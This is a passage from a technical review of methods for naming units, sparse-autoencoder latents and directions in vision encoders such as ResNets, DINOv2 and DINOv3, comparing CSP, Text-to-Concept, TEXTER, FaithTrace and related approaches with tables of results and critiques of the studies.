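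v(γ) = 0.6 carton + 0.8 (1 − γ) cat

| Strength γ | Score for "carton" | Score for "cat" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | cat |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | carton |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | carton |

The label is wrong without subtraction and becomes correct once γ exceeds 0.25. In practice the two word vectors will overlap, so removing "cat" also removes a little of "carton".

CSP can also remove too much. One latent in Bouanani and colleagues' tests responded to elephants, and its contrast images showed other animals in the same habitat. Full subtraction suppressed what elephants shared with these animals and produced the label "elephant tree", which is a plant, while subtraction at half strength produced "African elephant".

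Subtraction is riskier when all the images look alike. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, the top and contrast images had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction shortens a vector of length 1 to 0.28, and what remains may be mostly noise. With the standard labels, full-strength CSP did worse on this test than both SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect.

The same contrast images can improve the candidate words. Bouanani and colleagues showed a vision-language model both the top images and the contrast images, and asked for concepts that occur only in the top images. For 200 latents of a CLIP model, this produced 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 from the top images alone. The new labels also correlated better with the activations for all but one of the vision-language models tried.

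### Results on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101

Bouanani and colleagues tested CSP on channels from the last stage of two supervised encoders, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. From each encoder, they took the 200 channels with the highest average activation. They used the ImageNet validation images as the probing set and labelled each channel from its 30 top images. To check a label, they used an image generator to make pictures of it, then measured the channel's average activation on those pictures as a percentage of its highest activation in the probing set. Linear Explanations, an older method they compared with CSP, instead fits concept scores to a unit's whole range of activations.

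| Method | ResNet-50, class names | ResNet-50, extra labels | ResNet-101, class names | ResNet-101, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 28.2 | 34.1 | 35.3 | 39.8 |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.9 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 | 38.9 | 36.2 | 40.3 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 31.2 | 38.7 | 37.4 | 41.8 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 34.4 | 41.2 | 37.1 | 41.7 |

The vision-language model proposed the extra labels from top and contrast images together. Adding them helped more than changing the scoring method. On ResNet-50, the extra labels raised CLIP-Dissect by 7.8 points, while switching from CLIP-Dissect to full-strength CSP with the original names added 3.3. Anyone who already uses CLIP-Dissect would therefore do well to improve the concept bank first.

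CSP's advantage on ResNet-101 is about 1 point, and each figure in the table has a standard error of about 2. Bouanani and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage when they compared the methods unit by unit, but they pooled the two ResNets with latents from a CLIP model. The evidence that CSP is better is good for ResNet-50 and weak for ResNet-101 alone.

CSP compares less favourably on other measures. It and Linear Explanations were nearly equal on how well a channel's activation separates generated pictures of the label from random photographs. On ResNet-50, the correlation between activation and the label's presence in real photographs was 24.7 per cent for Linear Explanations and 21.6 per cent for CSP. CSP is thus good at finding a word for what activates a unit strongly, but somewhat worse at describing its moderate activations.

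Labels for individual channels illustrate the extra precision. For one ResNet-50 channel, SemanticLens produced the label "resort area", Linear Explanations "palm" and CSP "thatch palm", a kind of palm that often grows at resorts. CSP labelled a ResNet-101 channel that responded to green sports surfaces "miniature golf" when it used only the top images, and "green court" when it also used the contrast images. Generated pictures of a green court still produced only 23 per cent of the channel's highest activation, compared with 21 per cent for miniature golf.

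### Latents of DINOv2 and DINOv3

Studies of self-supervised encoders have mostly named sparse-autoencoder latents rather than neurons. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the patch vectors of DINOv2, ViT (an older vision transformer) and SigLIP (a CLIP-style model). To name a latent, they divided the images that activated it most into 4 by 4 grids and had a captioning model describe the textures, shapes and colours in each cell. A language model then received the captions from five images and the latent's activation in every cell, and inferred the common concept.

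The same language model then predicts the activations in ten other images, five of them random, from their captions and the inferred concept alone. The score for a latent is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. These are the averages for a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

| Design of the sparse autoencoder | DINOv2 | ViT | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
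| TopK | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The designs differ in how they keep most coefficients at or near zero. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, while matching pursuit picks directions one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. The design evidently matters far more than whether the encoder learned from captions. SigLIP's latents were the easiest to name with one design and the hardest with another.

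At the best average score, 0.43, the predictions account for only about a fifth of the variation in activation. The labelling method may be the reason, because the language model works from captions, which lose visual detail, and many of the concepts it produced were generic. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the problem is poor captions or latents that are hard to name. The labels do contain information, since shuffling the captions lowered the score for one DINOv2 autoencoder from 0.35 to −0.01.

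A small survey suggests that people would not do much better than the language model. Participants looked at the top images of two latents, and most recognised "branches" and "water", as the model had. When predicting activations on new images, their scores averaged 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the model. Two latents are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since both are easy to name.

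Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, set a harder test for latents of DINOv3 and of SigLIP 2, the successor of SigLIP. They first discarded latents that never activated, activated too often or responded largely to backgrounds, and drew 1,000 from the rest. For each, they chose five pairs of images that the encoder represents similarly but on which the latent's activation differs strongly. GPT-5.6-Terra, a vision-language model, had to pick the image with the higher activation, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The following accuracies are for DINOv3, with different kinds of help:

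| Help available | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| The same plus reconstructions | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the text descriptions after looking at the top images, but it still did worse with the descriptions than with the images, except on ImageNet, where it did almost equally well with both. If we assume that a description either gives the model enough information to answer a pair correctly or leaves it to guess, the descriptions were enough for about half of the ImageNet pairs but only a quarter of the bird pairs. Labels for DINOv3 latents thus work better for broad categories than for differences between similar birds. Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured the agreement between vision and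 language models.

Descriptions of SigLIP 2 latents were no more accurate, at 59.8 per cent on birds and 71.1 per cent on ImageNet. Together with Chiaburu and colleagues' results, this is evidence against the idea that features learned without captions are especially hard to describe. The comparison isn't exact, because the two encoders have different latents and therefore different test pairs.

Images with low activation raised the accuracy by 6 to 7 points on birds and cars. This supports the case for contrast images on an encoder that Bouanani and colleagues did not test. Gu and colleagues' own proposal, the reconstructions in the last row, added less. They change a latent's coefficient z in a patch vector h by a factor γ,

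h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

where w is the latent's direction. A factor of 0 removes the latent and a factor of 2 doubles it. A separately trained decoder turns the changed vectors back into a picture, so a person can see, for instance, spots becoming denser. This can separate two latents that activate on the same patch of feathers, one for the presence of a pattern and the other for its density. On ImageNet, however, the reconstructions slightly reduced accuracy.

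Both studies report averages, which do not show how many latents were hard to name. Gu and colleagues do note that many features are hard for people to describe and to match to any word list. Their figures probably overstate how well DINOv3's latents as a whole can be labelled, because the researchers had already removed those that respond to backgrounds.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes a dictionary of 32,000 concepts for DINO, some of which may be difficult to label. They include boundaries, depth cues, illumination and motion blur. Among the features most relevant to classification are "Elsewhere" detectors, which respond everywhere except on a particular object. If a rabbit sits on a lawn, such a feature activates on the grass, but only because there is a rabbit in the picture. A labeller would write "grass" after seeing only cropped regions, or "rabbit" after seeing whole images.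 An accurate label would be a phrase such as "the surroundings of a rabbit", which no ordinary concept bank contains.

The same work questions whether labels should be given to single directions. It proposes that DINO's patch vectors are mixtures of typical examples, so that a concept corresponds to a region of the space, but describes its evidence as preliminary. If this is right, two latents with the same label may belong to one concept that the autoencoder has split.

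Latents can be useful even without good labels. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to DINOv2 using ImageNet, and found that the latents support competitive classification on images unlike the training data. This shows that the latents carry information, but it is weak evidence about whether a person could name them.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid labelling visual latents by training a linear layer that passes DINOv2's patch vectors to a language model whose latents already have labels. An extra term in the training objective keeps the patch vectors in a form that the language model's autoencoder can reconstruct. A patch that activates the latent labelled "cat" then takes that label. With DINOv2 and the language model Gemma-2-2B,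 the patch that most activated a latent lay on the right object in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for CLIP.

This is a striking advantage for an encoder trained without captions, and Kravets and colleagues attribute it to DINOv2's training on local image content. But training the linear layer takes more than a million image-text examples. The labels also apply to the language model's latents after the translation, so they describe what the language model can extract from DINOv2's vectors and do not name any unit inside DINOv2.

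### From a word to a direction

A developer often has a specific question, such as whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. Labelling thousands of units in the hope that one gets the name "striped" is an indirect way to answer it. In 2018, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, a method that starts from the word instead.

The concept activation vector method starts with a set of images that show a concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random images. It runs both sets through the target model and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations of the striped images. The method needs neither CLIP nor captions, because people choose the images to match a word.

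To find out whether a prediction depends on the concept, they computed how the class score h changes when the activation moves a little along v:

sensitivity = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The concept's score for the class "zebra" is the fraction of zebra images on which this number is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the classifier's output for "zebra" on 90% of zebra images. If a linear classifier is applied directly to the representation, the gradient ∇h is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1 and the size of the sensitivity is more informative. For DINOv2, h must come from an attached classifier.

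A linear classifier always returns some direction, even for a concept that the encoder does not represent, so it needs testing on held-out images. Co-occurrence is a problem here too. If most of the striped examples are photographs of zebras, v may point towards zebras. Dreyer and colleagues also object that the method only tests concepts that somebody thought of. An image classifier that recognises zebras by the savannah behind them could pass a test for stripes, and its reliance on the background would go unnoticed.

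*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to supply the examples. Its method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), treats one class at a time. For "cat", a language model generates 25 short phrases such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes". LAD then draws a small red circle at one of 49 places in an image and uses CLIP to compare the circled image with each phrase. Repeating this for all 49 places gives a rough map of where CLIP finds pointy ears.

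The maps form a matrix S with one row per place and one column per phrase. The classifier's activations at the same places form a matrix A with one column per channel. LAD looks for the matrix W, without negative entries, that makes the approximation

A ≈ S Wᵀ

as close as possible. Each column of W is then a direction in the classifier's own space with a phrase attached. Suppose "pointy ears" scores 1 at one place and 0 elsewhere, and "green eyes" scores 1 only at another place. If a channel's activations there are 5 and 1, its entry is 5 in the direction for ears and 1 in the direction for eyes. For a new image, LAD keeps W fixed and estimates how much of each direction the activations contain, without using CLIP again.

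CRAFT, the method that explained the astronaut as "shovel", learns both matrices from the activations and leaves the naming to people. FACE, a later relative, also makes the reconstructed activations reproduce the classifier's output. Akash and colleagues compared them on a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes. They measured how well the prediction recovers when they add the most important concepts, and how far it falls when they remove them:

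| Method | Adding concepts | Removing concepts |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| LAD with learned maps instead of CLIP's | 0.942 | 0.507 |

LAD's named directions thus influence the classifier about as much as FACE's unnamed ones. Results for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes were similar. Increasing the number of phrases from 25 to 100 raised the removal score on ImageNet to 0.956 but made the explanations longer.

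Akash and colleagues conclude from the last row that language determines which directions the method finds. The comparison shows that CLIP's maps lead to more influential directions than learned maps do, but not that the phrases are correct, because a direction can affect the prediction even when it is mislabelled. Repeating the test with phrases from another class would help settle whether they are.

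Their results on skin lesions illustrate the risk. Phrases such as "irregular shape" corresponded mainly to the edge of the lesion and the surrounding skin, whereas dermatologists pay most attention to the pattern inside the lesion. Removing the named concepts had much less effect for skin lesions (a score of 0.418) than for photographs of the retina (0.954).

LAD also failed on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. It reconstructed the patch vectors well, but the removal score fell to 0.02. One reason is that this model classifies from a separate summary vector, which had gathered information from the patches before the researchers changed them. The maps were also poor. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" highlighted the rocks and water around a crocodile. Since DINOv2 and DINOv3 are also mainly vision transformers, LAD's results on ResNets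 give little reason to expect it would name their directions correctly.

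## Translating a representation into CLIP's space

Text-to-Concept, which Moayeri and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a single map from the target model's representation space into CLIP's. A developer can then compare any phrase with any image the target model has processed. This avoids the new work that labelling from images requires for every unit, and the new images that building a direction from examples requires for every word.

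### Fitting the map

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the same images through the target model and through CLIP's image encoder.
2. Fit a map, called an aligner, that predicts CLIP's vector for an image from the target model's vector.
3. Insert a phrase into templates such as "a photo of the large …", run the results through CLIP's text encoder and average the vectors.
4. For a new image, apply the aligner to the target model's representation and compute the cosine similarity to the phrase's vector.

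Only the second step involves training, and it needs no labels or captions. Moayeri and colleagues used ImageNet's training photographs and a CLIP version called ViT-B/16. If f(x) is the target model's representation of image x and c(x) is CLIP's vector, the aligner has the form h(z) = Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector. Training chooses W and b to minimise

(1/n) Σₓ ‖W f(x) + b − c(x)‖²

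over the n training images. This is ordinary linear regression, repeated for each of the 512 numbers in CLIP's vector. For a ResNet-50, W has 512 rows and 2,048 columns, so the aligner has about a million adjustable numbers.

In the earlier example, an encoder's space was CLIP's space rotated a quarter-turn clockwise, so a photograph of a dog got the label "cat". Given enough pairs of vectors, least squares recovers the opposite rotation, which turns (p, q) into (−q, p), so the photograph gets the label "dog". Real encoders differ by more than a rotation, so some error always remains.

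Moayeri and colleagues restrict the map to this affine form because a more flexible map could change the meaning of the features it translates. An affine map can only rotate, stretch, flatten and shift the whole space. A deep network in place of W could learn to recognise stripes from information that cannot be read out of the target model's features linearly. A match with "striped" would then partly reflect what that network had learned.

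The conclusion that the aligner changes the content of a representation only minimally is too strong. The aligner's matrix W can multiply one direction by 100 and another by zero, so a feature that is weak in the target model may become prominent in CLIP's space.

Fitting the aligner takes little training and little data. Six passes through the images were enough, provided the researchers first rescaled each encoder's outputs to the same variance. In tests that mapped three encoders into the space of a self-supervised ResNet, fitting on a random fifth of ImageNet gave roughly the same accuracy as fitting on the full set. Fitting on the images from about a third of the classes did too, which is better evidence that the map generalises, because the tests then included classes it was not fitted on.

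A developer with labelled images could instead train the aligner to bring each image close to the text vector of its class name. Moayeri and colleagues tried this on two ResNets and two vision transformers. Accuracy was about 5 per cent higher than with regression on tasks similar to ImageNet, but about 11 per cent lower on unrelated tasks such as recognising textures. An aligner trained on labels can discard information that doesn't help to separate the classes. Moayeri and colleagues also suggest training on the target model's own predictions instead of the labels, which would keep the aligner closer to that model's behaviour.

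### How good is the fit?

Moayeri and colleagues measure the fit on new images in two ways. R-squared is the share of the variation in CLIP's vectors that the aligner predicts:

R² = 1 − Σₓ ‖h(f(x)) − c(x)‖² / Σₓ ‖c(x) − c̄‖²

where c̄ is CLIP's average vector. A map that always predicts the average scores 0 and a perfect map scores 1. Many pairs of encoders scored above 0.6, and pairs with the same architecture or training method scored higher. At 0.6, two fifths of the variation is still missing, and R-squared does not indicate which concepts it contains.

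Retained accuracy measures how well the translated vectors still work for classification. The researchers translate the image vectors into another encoder's space, apply that encoder's classifier and divide the resulting accuracy by the accuracy the encoder reaches with its own vectors. If the translated vectors give 60 per cent and the encoder's own give 75, retained accuracy is 0.8.

The ratio can exceed 1. Supervised vision transformers scored higher with other models' classifiers than those models did with their own classifiers, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute to the transformers' richer representations. Retained accuracy therefore partly measures the quality of the encoder, so a strong encoder can hide losses caused by translation.

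Most encoders translated well into CLIP's space, but CLIP's vectors translated less well into theirs. Moving the text vectors into the target model's space also worked less well than moving the images into CLIP's. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of dimensions. A map from 512 dimensions to 2,048 can reach at most a 512-dimensional slice of the larger space, so it cannot reproduce anything outside it. They also note that representations contain much redundancy, so a slice could hold most of what matters, and the number of dimensions may not be the whole explanation.

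By the same reasoning, small vision transformers should be harder to translate than ResNets, because their representations have fewer dimensions than CLIP's. The label-based aligner has an easier job than reproducing CLIP's vectors, and the transformers did gain more from it on tasks similar to ImageNet. They gained 8.5 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for the ResNets.

### Categories, colours and digits

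Moayeri and colleagues tested the translation by using it for zero-shot classification. The target models had about 25 million parameters and were trained only on ImageNet. The CLIP model that supplied the text vectors had about 80 million parameters and was trained on roughly 300 times as many images.

One task was sorting ImageNet animals into 17 broad groups such as salamanders, turtles and lizards. Self-supervised vision transformers reached 85 per cent accuracy, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing. In a few tests of this kind, a target model beat CLIP. The method also worked on images unlike ImageNet's, including small pixelated photographs and pictures of clothing.

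The encoders evidently store these groups in a form that a linear map can extract. The encoders had no supervision about any classes, but the aligner learned to reproduce CLIP's vectors, and CLIP had learned from captions to separate lizards from turtles. Moayeri and colleagues' claim that the models had no such supervision is therefore misleading. The result is close to that of a linear probe with CLIP as the labeller and, like a probe, it does not show whether the target model uses the distinction for anything.

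More surprisingly, most target models beat CLIP on the colour test. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that CLIP may be less sensitive to colour, which would fit the comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which DINO responded more to colours and styles than CLIP did. However, the result is too weak to support a general claim about colour. The test had only 11 images, so a single answer changes the score by 9 percentage points. Each image was also a patch of one solid colour, very different from the photographs used to fit the aligner.

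On handwritten digits and house numbers, most target models scored only slightly above chance. A ResNet adversarially trained to resist tiny changes to the pixels did about twice as well as the others on handwritten digits. It still did far worse than CLIP, which also did poorly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models may not have learned what distinguishes digits, since this would hardly help with ImageNet.

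The aligner could also be responsible. ImageNet photographs seldom differ mainly in which digit they show, so translating that difference incorrectly would add little to the least-squares error. A linear probe trained on labelled digits would distinguish the two explanations. If it succeeded where Text-to-Concept failed, the information would be present in the target model but lost in the mapping to CLIP's space. A failed match with a phrase is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the concept.

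### Attributes and a concept bottleneck model

Text-to-Concept can also supply the concept scores for a concept bottleneck model. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes for which people had marked 28 attributes. They translated a ResNet-50's representations, computed the similarity of each image to each attribute name, and trained a linear layer to predict the class from the 28 similarities.

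The human annotations served only to check the scores. The average AUROC was 0.8, meaning that an image with an attribute scored higher than one without it in about 80 per cent of random pairs. Guessing would give 0.5. About 72 per cent of the attributes reached at least 0.75. The scores were nearly perfect for names of parts and least reliable for colours. Since these are real photographs, the weak result for colours is another reason to doubt the colour test.

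The concept bottleneck model classified 93.8 per cent of images correctly, compared with 94.5 per cent for a linear classifier that received the true attributes. The gap is small even though the similarities measure the attributes with an AUROC of only 0.8, so they probably carry information about the class beyond the attributes they are named after. For example, the score for "wings" might rise for anything that resembles an aeroplane, whether or not its wings are visible. Repeating the test with 28 unrelated phrases would show how much of the accuracy depends on the words.

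Moayeri and colleagues give an example of how such a model might help with debugging. It classified a truck as a ship, and the concept that most favoured "ship" over "truck" was "blue". They suggest that the model associates ships with blue water and sky, and that the blue sky behind the truck caused the mistake. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on a colour score, the least reliable kind. A developer should change the sky and rerun the image before accepting the explanation.

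Other uses depend less on naming what happens inside the model, because the labels describe images, which a person can check by looking. A developer can search a collection for orange cats that are not indoors by setting a separate similarity threshold for each condition, which avoids CLIP's difficulty with the word "not". The same similarities can show how two datasets differ. For instance, scores for "indoors" were clearly higher on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs taken in people's homes, than on ImageNet.

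### From a vector back to a word

Text-to-Concept requires someone to think of the phrase first. Moayeri and colleagues also tried the reverse, which they call concept-to-text. They translated a vector into CLIP's space and put it into words with ZeroCap, an existing captioning method that uses a CLIP vector to guide the language model GPT-2. They had ZeroCap complete "Image of a" with one word.

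They tested this on the final layers of three ImageNet classifiers. Such a layer has one vector of weights per class, and a class's score is essentially the dot product of that vector with the image's representation. These vectors make a good test because the right answer is known. For every class, two annotators looked at a collage of its images and judged the decoded word, with the following results in per cent:

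| Classifier | Relevant to the images | Main object or a similar one | Main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin (supervised transformer) | 94.5 | 84.6 | 69.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.1 | 88.4 | 71.4 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 92.2 | 76.5 | 60.5 |

Moayeri and colleagues conclude from the first column that the method works in over 92 per cent of cases. But "relevant" is a lenient standard, because it includes any other object that is common in the images. The last column, which averages 67 per cent, is closer to what people expect of a label.

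The annotators also had four possible answers to choose from and gave the same one only 54 per cent of the time. The study gives 6.25 per cent as the agreement expected by chance, but two people choosing at random among four answers would agree 25 per cent of the time. Without ratings for words decoded from other classes, it is hard to tell how generous the annotators were.

Some decoded words match the class, while others have no obvious connection to it. All three classifiers produced "lion" for the lion class. For the wallaby, the words were "deer", "bunny" and "shrew", and for the ballpoint pen they were "3", "glucose" and "neuron". DINO's vector for the water tower was decoded as "freeway". Moayeri and colleagues suggest that such mismatched words may reveal an incidental feature that the classifier associates with the class. This explanation of "freeway" is worth testing, since the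 word could equally be an error introduced by the aligner or GPT-2.

The researchers had to rescale the class vectors to match the representations used to fit the aligner, which made a large difference. This is probably because if a class vector w is very short, Ww + b is almost equal to b, so every class would get nearly the same word.

Another problem remains after rescaling, because a class vector consists of weights and is not the representation of any image. If the aligner doubles one coordinate of every image's representation, the matching weight has to be halved to keep the scores unchanged, but concept-to-text doubles it. The two ways of transforming the weights agree only if the aligner is a rotation or reflection.

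### Why accuracy does not prove that a direction has the right name

Zero-shot accuracy tests whole representations. An image counts as correct if the right phrase scores higher than the other candidates, no matter how distorted the scores are. Labelling a neuron or a sparse-autoencoder latent requires much more, because the map must translate one particular direction correctly.

For a ResNet-50, the aligner compresses 2,048 numbers into 512, so the representation can change in at least 1,536 independent directions without affecting the translated vector. If a unit's direction is one of these, no phrase can describe it, yet zero-shot accuracy is unaffected. Most real units probably lie partly in such directions, and their labels cover only the part that the aligner preserves.

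Least squares also gives the most weight to whatever varies most in CLIP's vectors across ImageNet. A direction that matters for only a few unusual images contributes little to the error, so the aligner can translate it badly and still have a low average error. An aligner can even name every test image correctly and still give a direction the wrong name.

The tests by Moayeri and colleagues support using Text-to-Concept to describe images and broad categories, but they give much less support for the name it gives any single direction.

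### Isolating what decided the prediction

A translated representation describes everything the encoder registered in an image, including things that did not influence the classification. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives the example of an image of a cat lying on cushions. The classifier predicted "cat", and Text-to-Concept explained the prediction with "cushions", while the paper's own method, TEXTER, produced "whisker spots".

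TEXTER starts by finding the units that contributed most to the predicted class. It uses integrated gradients, which gives unit j with activation zⱼ the contribution

sⱼ = zⱼ × (average of ∂F/∂zⱼ as the activations grow from zero to z)

where F is the score of the predicted class. If only a linear layer follows, the contribution is simply the activation times its weight. A unit with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. TEXTER keeps the six units with the highest contributions.

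It then makes a picture of what these six units respond to, which Yamauchi and colleagues call a concept image. An optimiser starts from an artificial image and changes it step by step to increase the sum of the units' activations. To keep the result from turning into noise, the optimiser leaves the strength of each spatial frequency fixed and changes only where the patterns lie.

TEXTER runs six crops of the concept image through the classifier's encoder, translates the outputs with the same kind of affine aligner as Text-to-Concept, and picks the phrases with the highest average similarity. The phrases come from a concept bank of 130 entries per class. GPT-3.5-turbo generates 100 from the class name alone, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, generates the other 30 from the class name and the photograph.

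The method works on transformers only if the units are latents of a sparse autoencoder. Yamauchi and colleagues checked how often the classifier gave the concept image the same class as the original photograph, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The figures are percentages:

| Classifier | Ordinary neurons | Sparse-autoencoder latents |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92 | 80 |
| ResNet-50 | 92 | 83 |
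| DINO ResNet-50 | 79 | 48 |
| ViT | 11 | 99 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8 | 89 |

The jump for the two transformers fits the view that their individual neurons mix unrelated features. The optimiser maximises units that TEXTER chose because they raise the score for the originally predicted class, so the classifier should usually assign the concept image to the same class. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that the image shows what decided the original prediction.

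### Does TEXTER give better explanations?

Yamauchi and colleagues compared the phrases with images by CLIP's similarity score. Which method wins depends on which images they use. These are the ImageNet results for two classifiers, with phrases drawn at random from the same concept bank as a baseline:

| Classifier and comparison image | Random phrases | Text-to-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
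| ResNet-50, concept image | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| ResNet-50, original photograph | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.311 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, concept image | 0.226 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, original photograph | 0.308 | 0.318 | 0.310 |

Each method scores best on the images it used to choose its phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues argue that concept images are the better standard because they show what drove the decision. But TEXTER made those images, so its lead on them is close to circular. The differences are also small, which is understandable because even a random phrase comes from a list written for the predicted class. An explanation of "cat" will therefore sound reasonable whatever the classifier responded to.

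A test on photographs with several objects avoids part of the circularity. A segmentation model marked the region that each phrase describes, and the researchers measured how much the class score changed when they deleted the region or inserted it into a blank image. TEXTER did best on all five classifiers. For example, its insertion score for DINO ViT-S/8 was 0.470, compared with 0.447 for Text-to-Concept and 0.432 for random phrases. On deletion, Text-to-Concept did no better than random phrases for most classifiers.

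This is the study's best evidence for TEXTER, although it concerns image regions more than words. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that "cat body" and "striped pattern" cover nearly the same pixels, so the test can't show which of them mattered. They also state that similarity scores do not measure causal faithfulness.

TEXTER adds a further source of error because its aligner was trained on photographs but is used to translate artificial images. TEXTER, Text-to-Concept and the concept maps of Akash and colleagues also all use the ViT-B/16 CLIP model, so they may agree on a word only because they share the same CLIP error.

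### Ranking phrases by their effect

The same three researchers later replaced similarity with a direct measure of influence. In May 2026, *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) introduced FaithTrace, which keeps the affine aligner but needs no concept image. For each phrase, FaithTrace finds the direction v in the classifier's own space that most quickly increases the translated image's similarity to the phrase. It then measures the phrase's influence as the sensitivity of the class score g to v, using the same formula as concept activation vectors but with v scaled to length 1.

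Similarity and influence can rank concepts differently. Suppose the aligner changes nothing and the image of a bird is z = (0.6, 0.8). The text vector for "birdseed" is (0, 1), so its similarity to the image is 0.8. The text vector for "orange plumage" is (1, 0), so its similarity is 0.6. The class score is g = z₁ + 0.5z₂, which equals 1.0 for this image.

| Phrase | Similarity | Direction v (length 1) | Influence |
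|---|---|---|---|
| Birdseed | 0.8 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.5 |
| Orange plumage | 0.6 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 |

Text-to-Concept would choose "birdseed", although moving the representation towards that label lowers the class score. FaithTrace would choose "orange plumage". In a similar real case, a photograph of a brambling, Text-to-Concept and TEXTER produced phrases about seeds and feeding on the ground, while FaithTrace produced "orange mottled plumage".

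Such disagreements are common. The following table gives the percentage of cases in which moving towards a method's top phrase lowered the score of the predicted class:

| Classifier | Random phrase | Text-to-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83 | 44 | 31 | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | 86 | 39 | 25 | 4 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 77 | 35 | 30 | 2 |
| ViT | 62 | 42 | 27 | 1 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 79 | 49 | 63 | 4 |

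FaithTrace's figures are not informative, because it selects phrases by the quantity that the table reports. The other columns show that Text-to-Concept's phrases do much better than random ones, but a third to a half of them point the wrong way.

TEXTER improves on this for four classifiers but does worse on DINO ViT-S/8, even though it beat Text-to-Concept there in the test with image regions. The two tests evidently measure different things. Their results may differ because TEXTER describes the concept image, while the influence score concerns the original photograph.

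As with LAD, a direction that affects the classifier can still have the wrong name, because the name comes from the aligner and CLIP.

### Removing a concept

Removing a concept is a stricter test of its influence. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) fit affine maps from a classifier's space to CLIP's and back. They can then erase a concept in CLIP's space and pass the result to the classifier's own final layer. They tested the approach on ResNet-18, VGG19 and CLIP, with photographs from RIVAL10 and satellite images from EuroSAT.

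One of their ways to erase a concept is to make the vector perpendicular to the concept's text vector while changing it as little as possible. For a concept vector t of length 1, this gives

z′ = z − (z · t) t

CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, so the method first subtracts the average image vector from each image vector and the average text vector from each concept's vector.

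Canizales and colleagues then look for two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are removed. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose removal changes the prediction. Both can contain several concepts, which matters when either of two concepts is sufficient for the prediction, because removing only one of them doesn't change it.

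Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows, since even 20 concepts have about a million combinations. The researchers therefore assume that once the prediction matches the original, restoring another concept won't change it, and they report evidence that this usually holds.

In one example, the concept "harbour" was enough to keep the prediction "ship". This may not mean that the classifier recognises ships by their surroundings, because CLIP's text vectors for "harbour" and "ship" probably overlap, in which case keeping "harbour" also keeps part of "ship". Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that erasing one concept can change the strength of others.

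Translating back from CLIP's space is another weak point, because Moayeri and colleagues found that maps out of the space lose more than maps into it. If translating an image to CLIP and back already changes the classifier's prediction, a change after erasing a concept can't be attributed to that concept. Canizales and colleagues check the quality of their maps, and anyone who applies the method to another encoder should first translate to CLIP and back with nothing erased.

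## Labelling attention heads and layers

Text-to-Concept and its successors translate a model's final representation, which combines contributions from every layer, so a developer can't use them to find out which part of the network supplied, say, the information about the background. The developer has to split the representation into the contributions of individual components and label each one. Gandelsman and colleagues worked out how to do this for CLIP, whose contributions already lie in a space shared with text. For any other encoder, the developer has to compute the contributions and then translate them.

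### CLIP's representation as a sum

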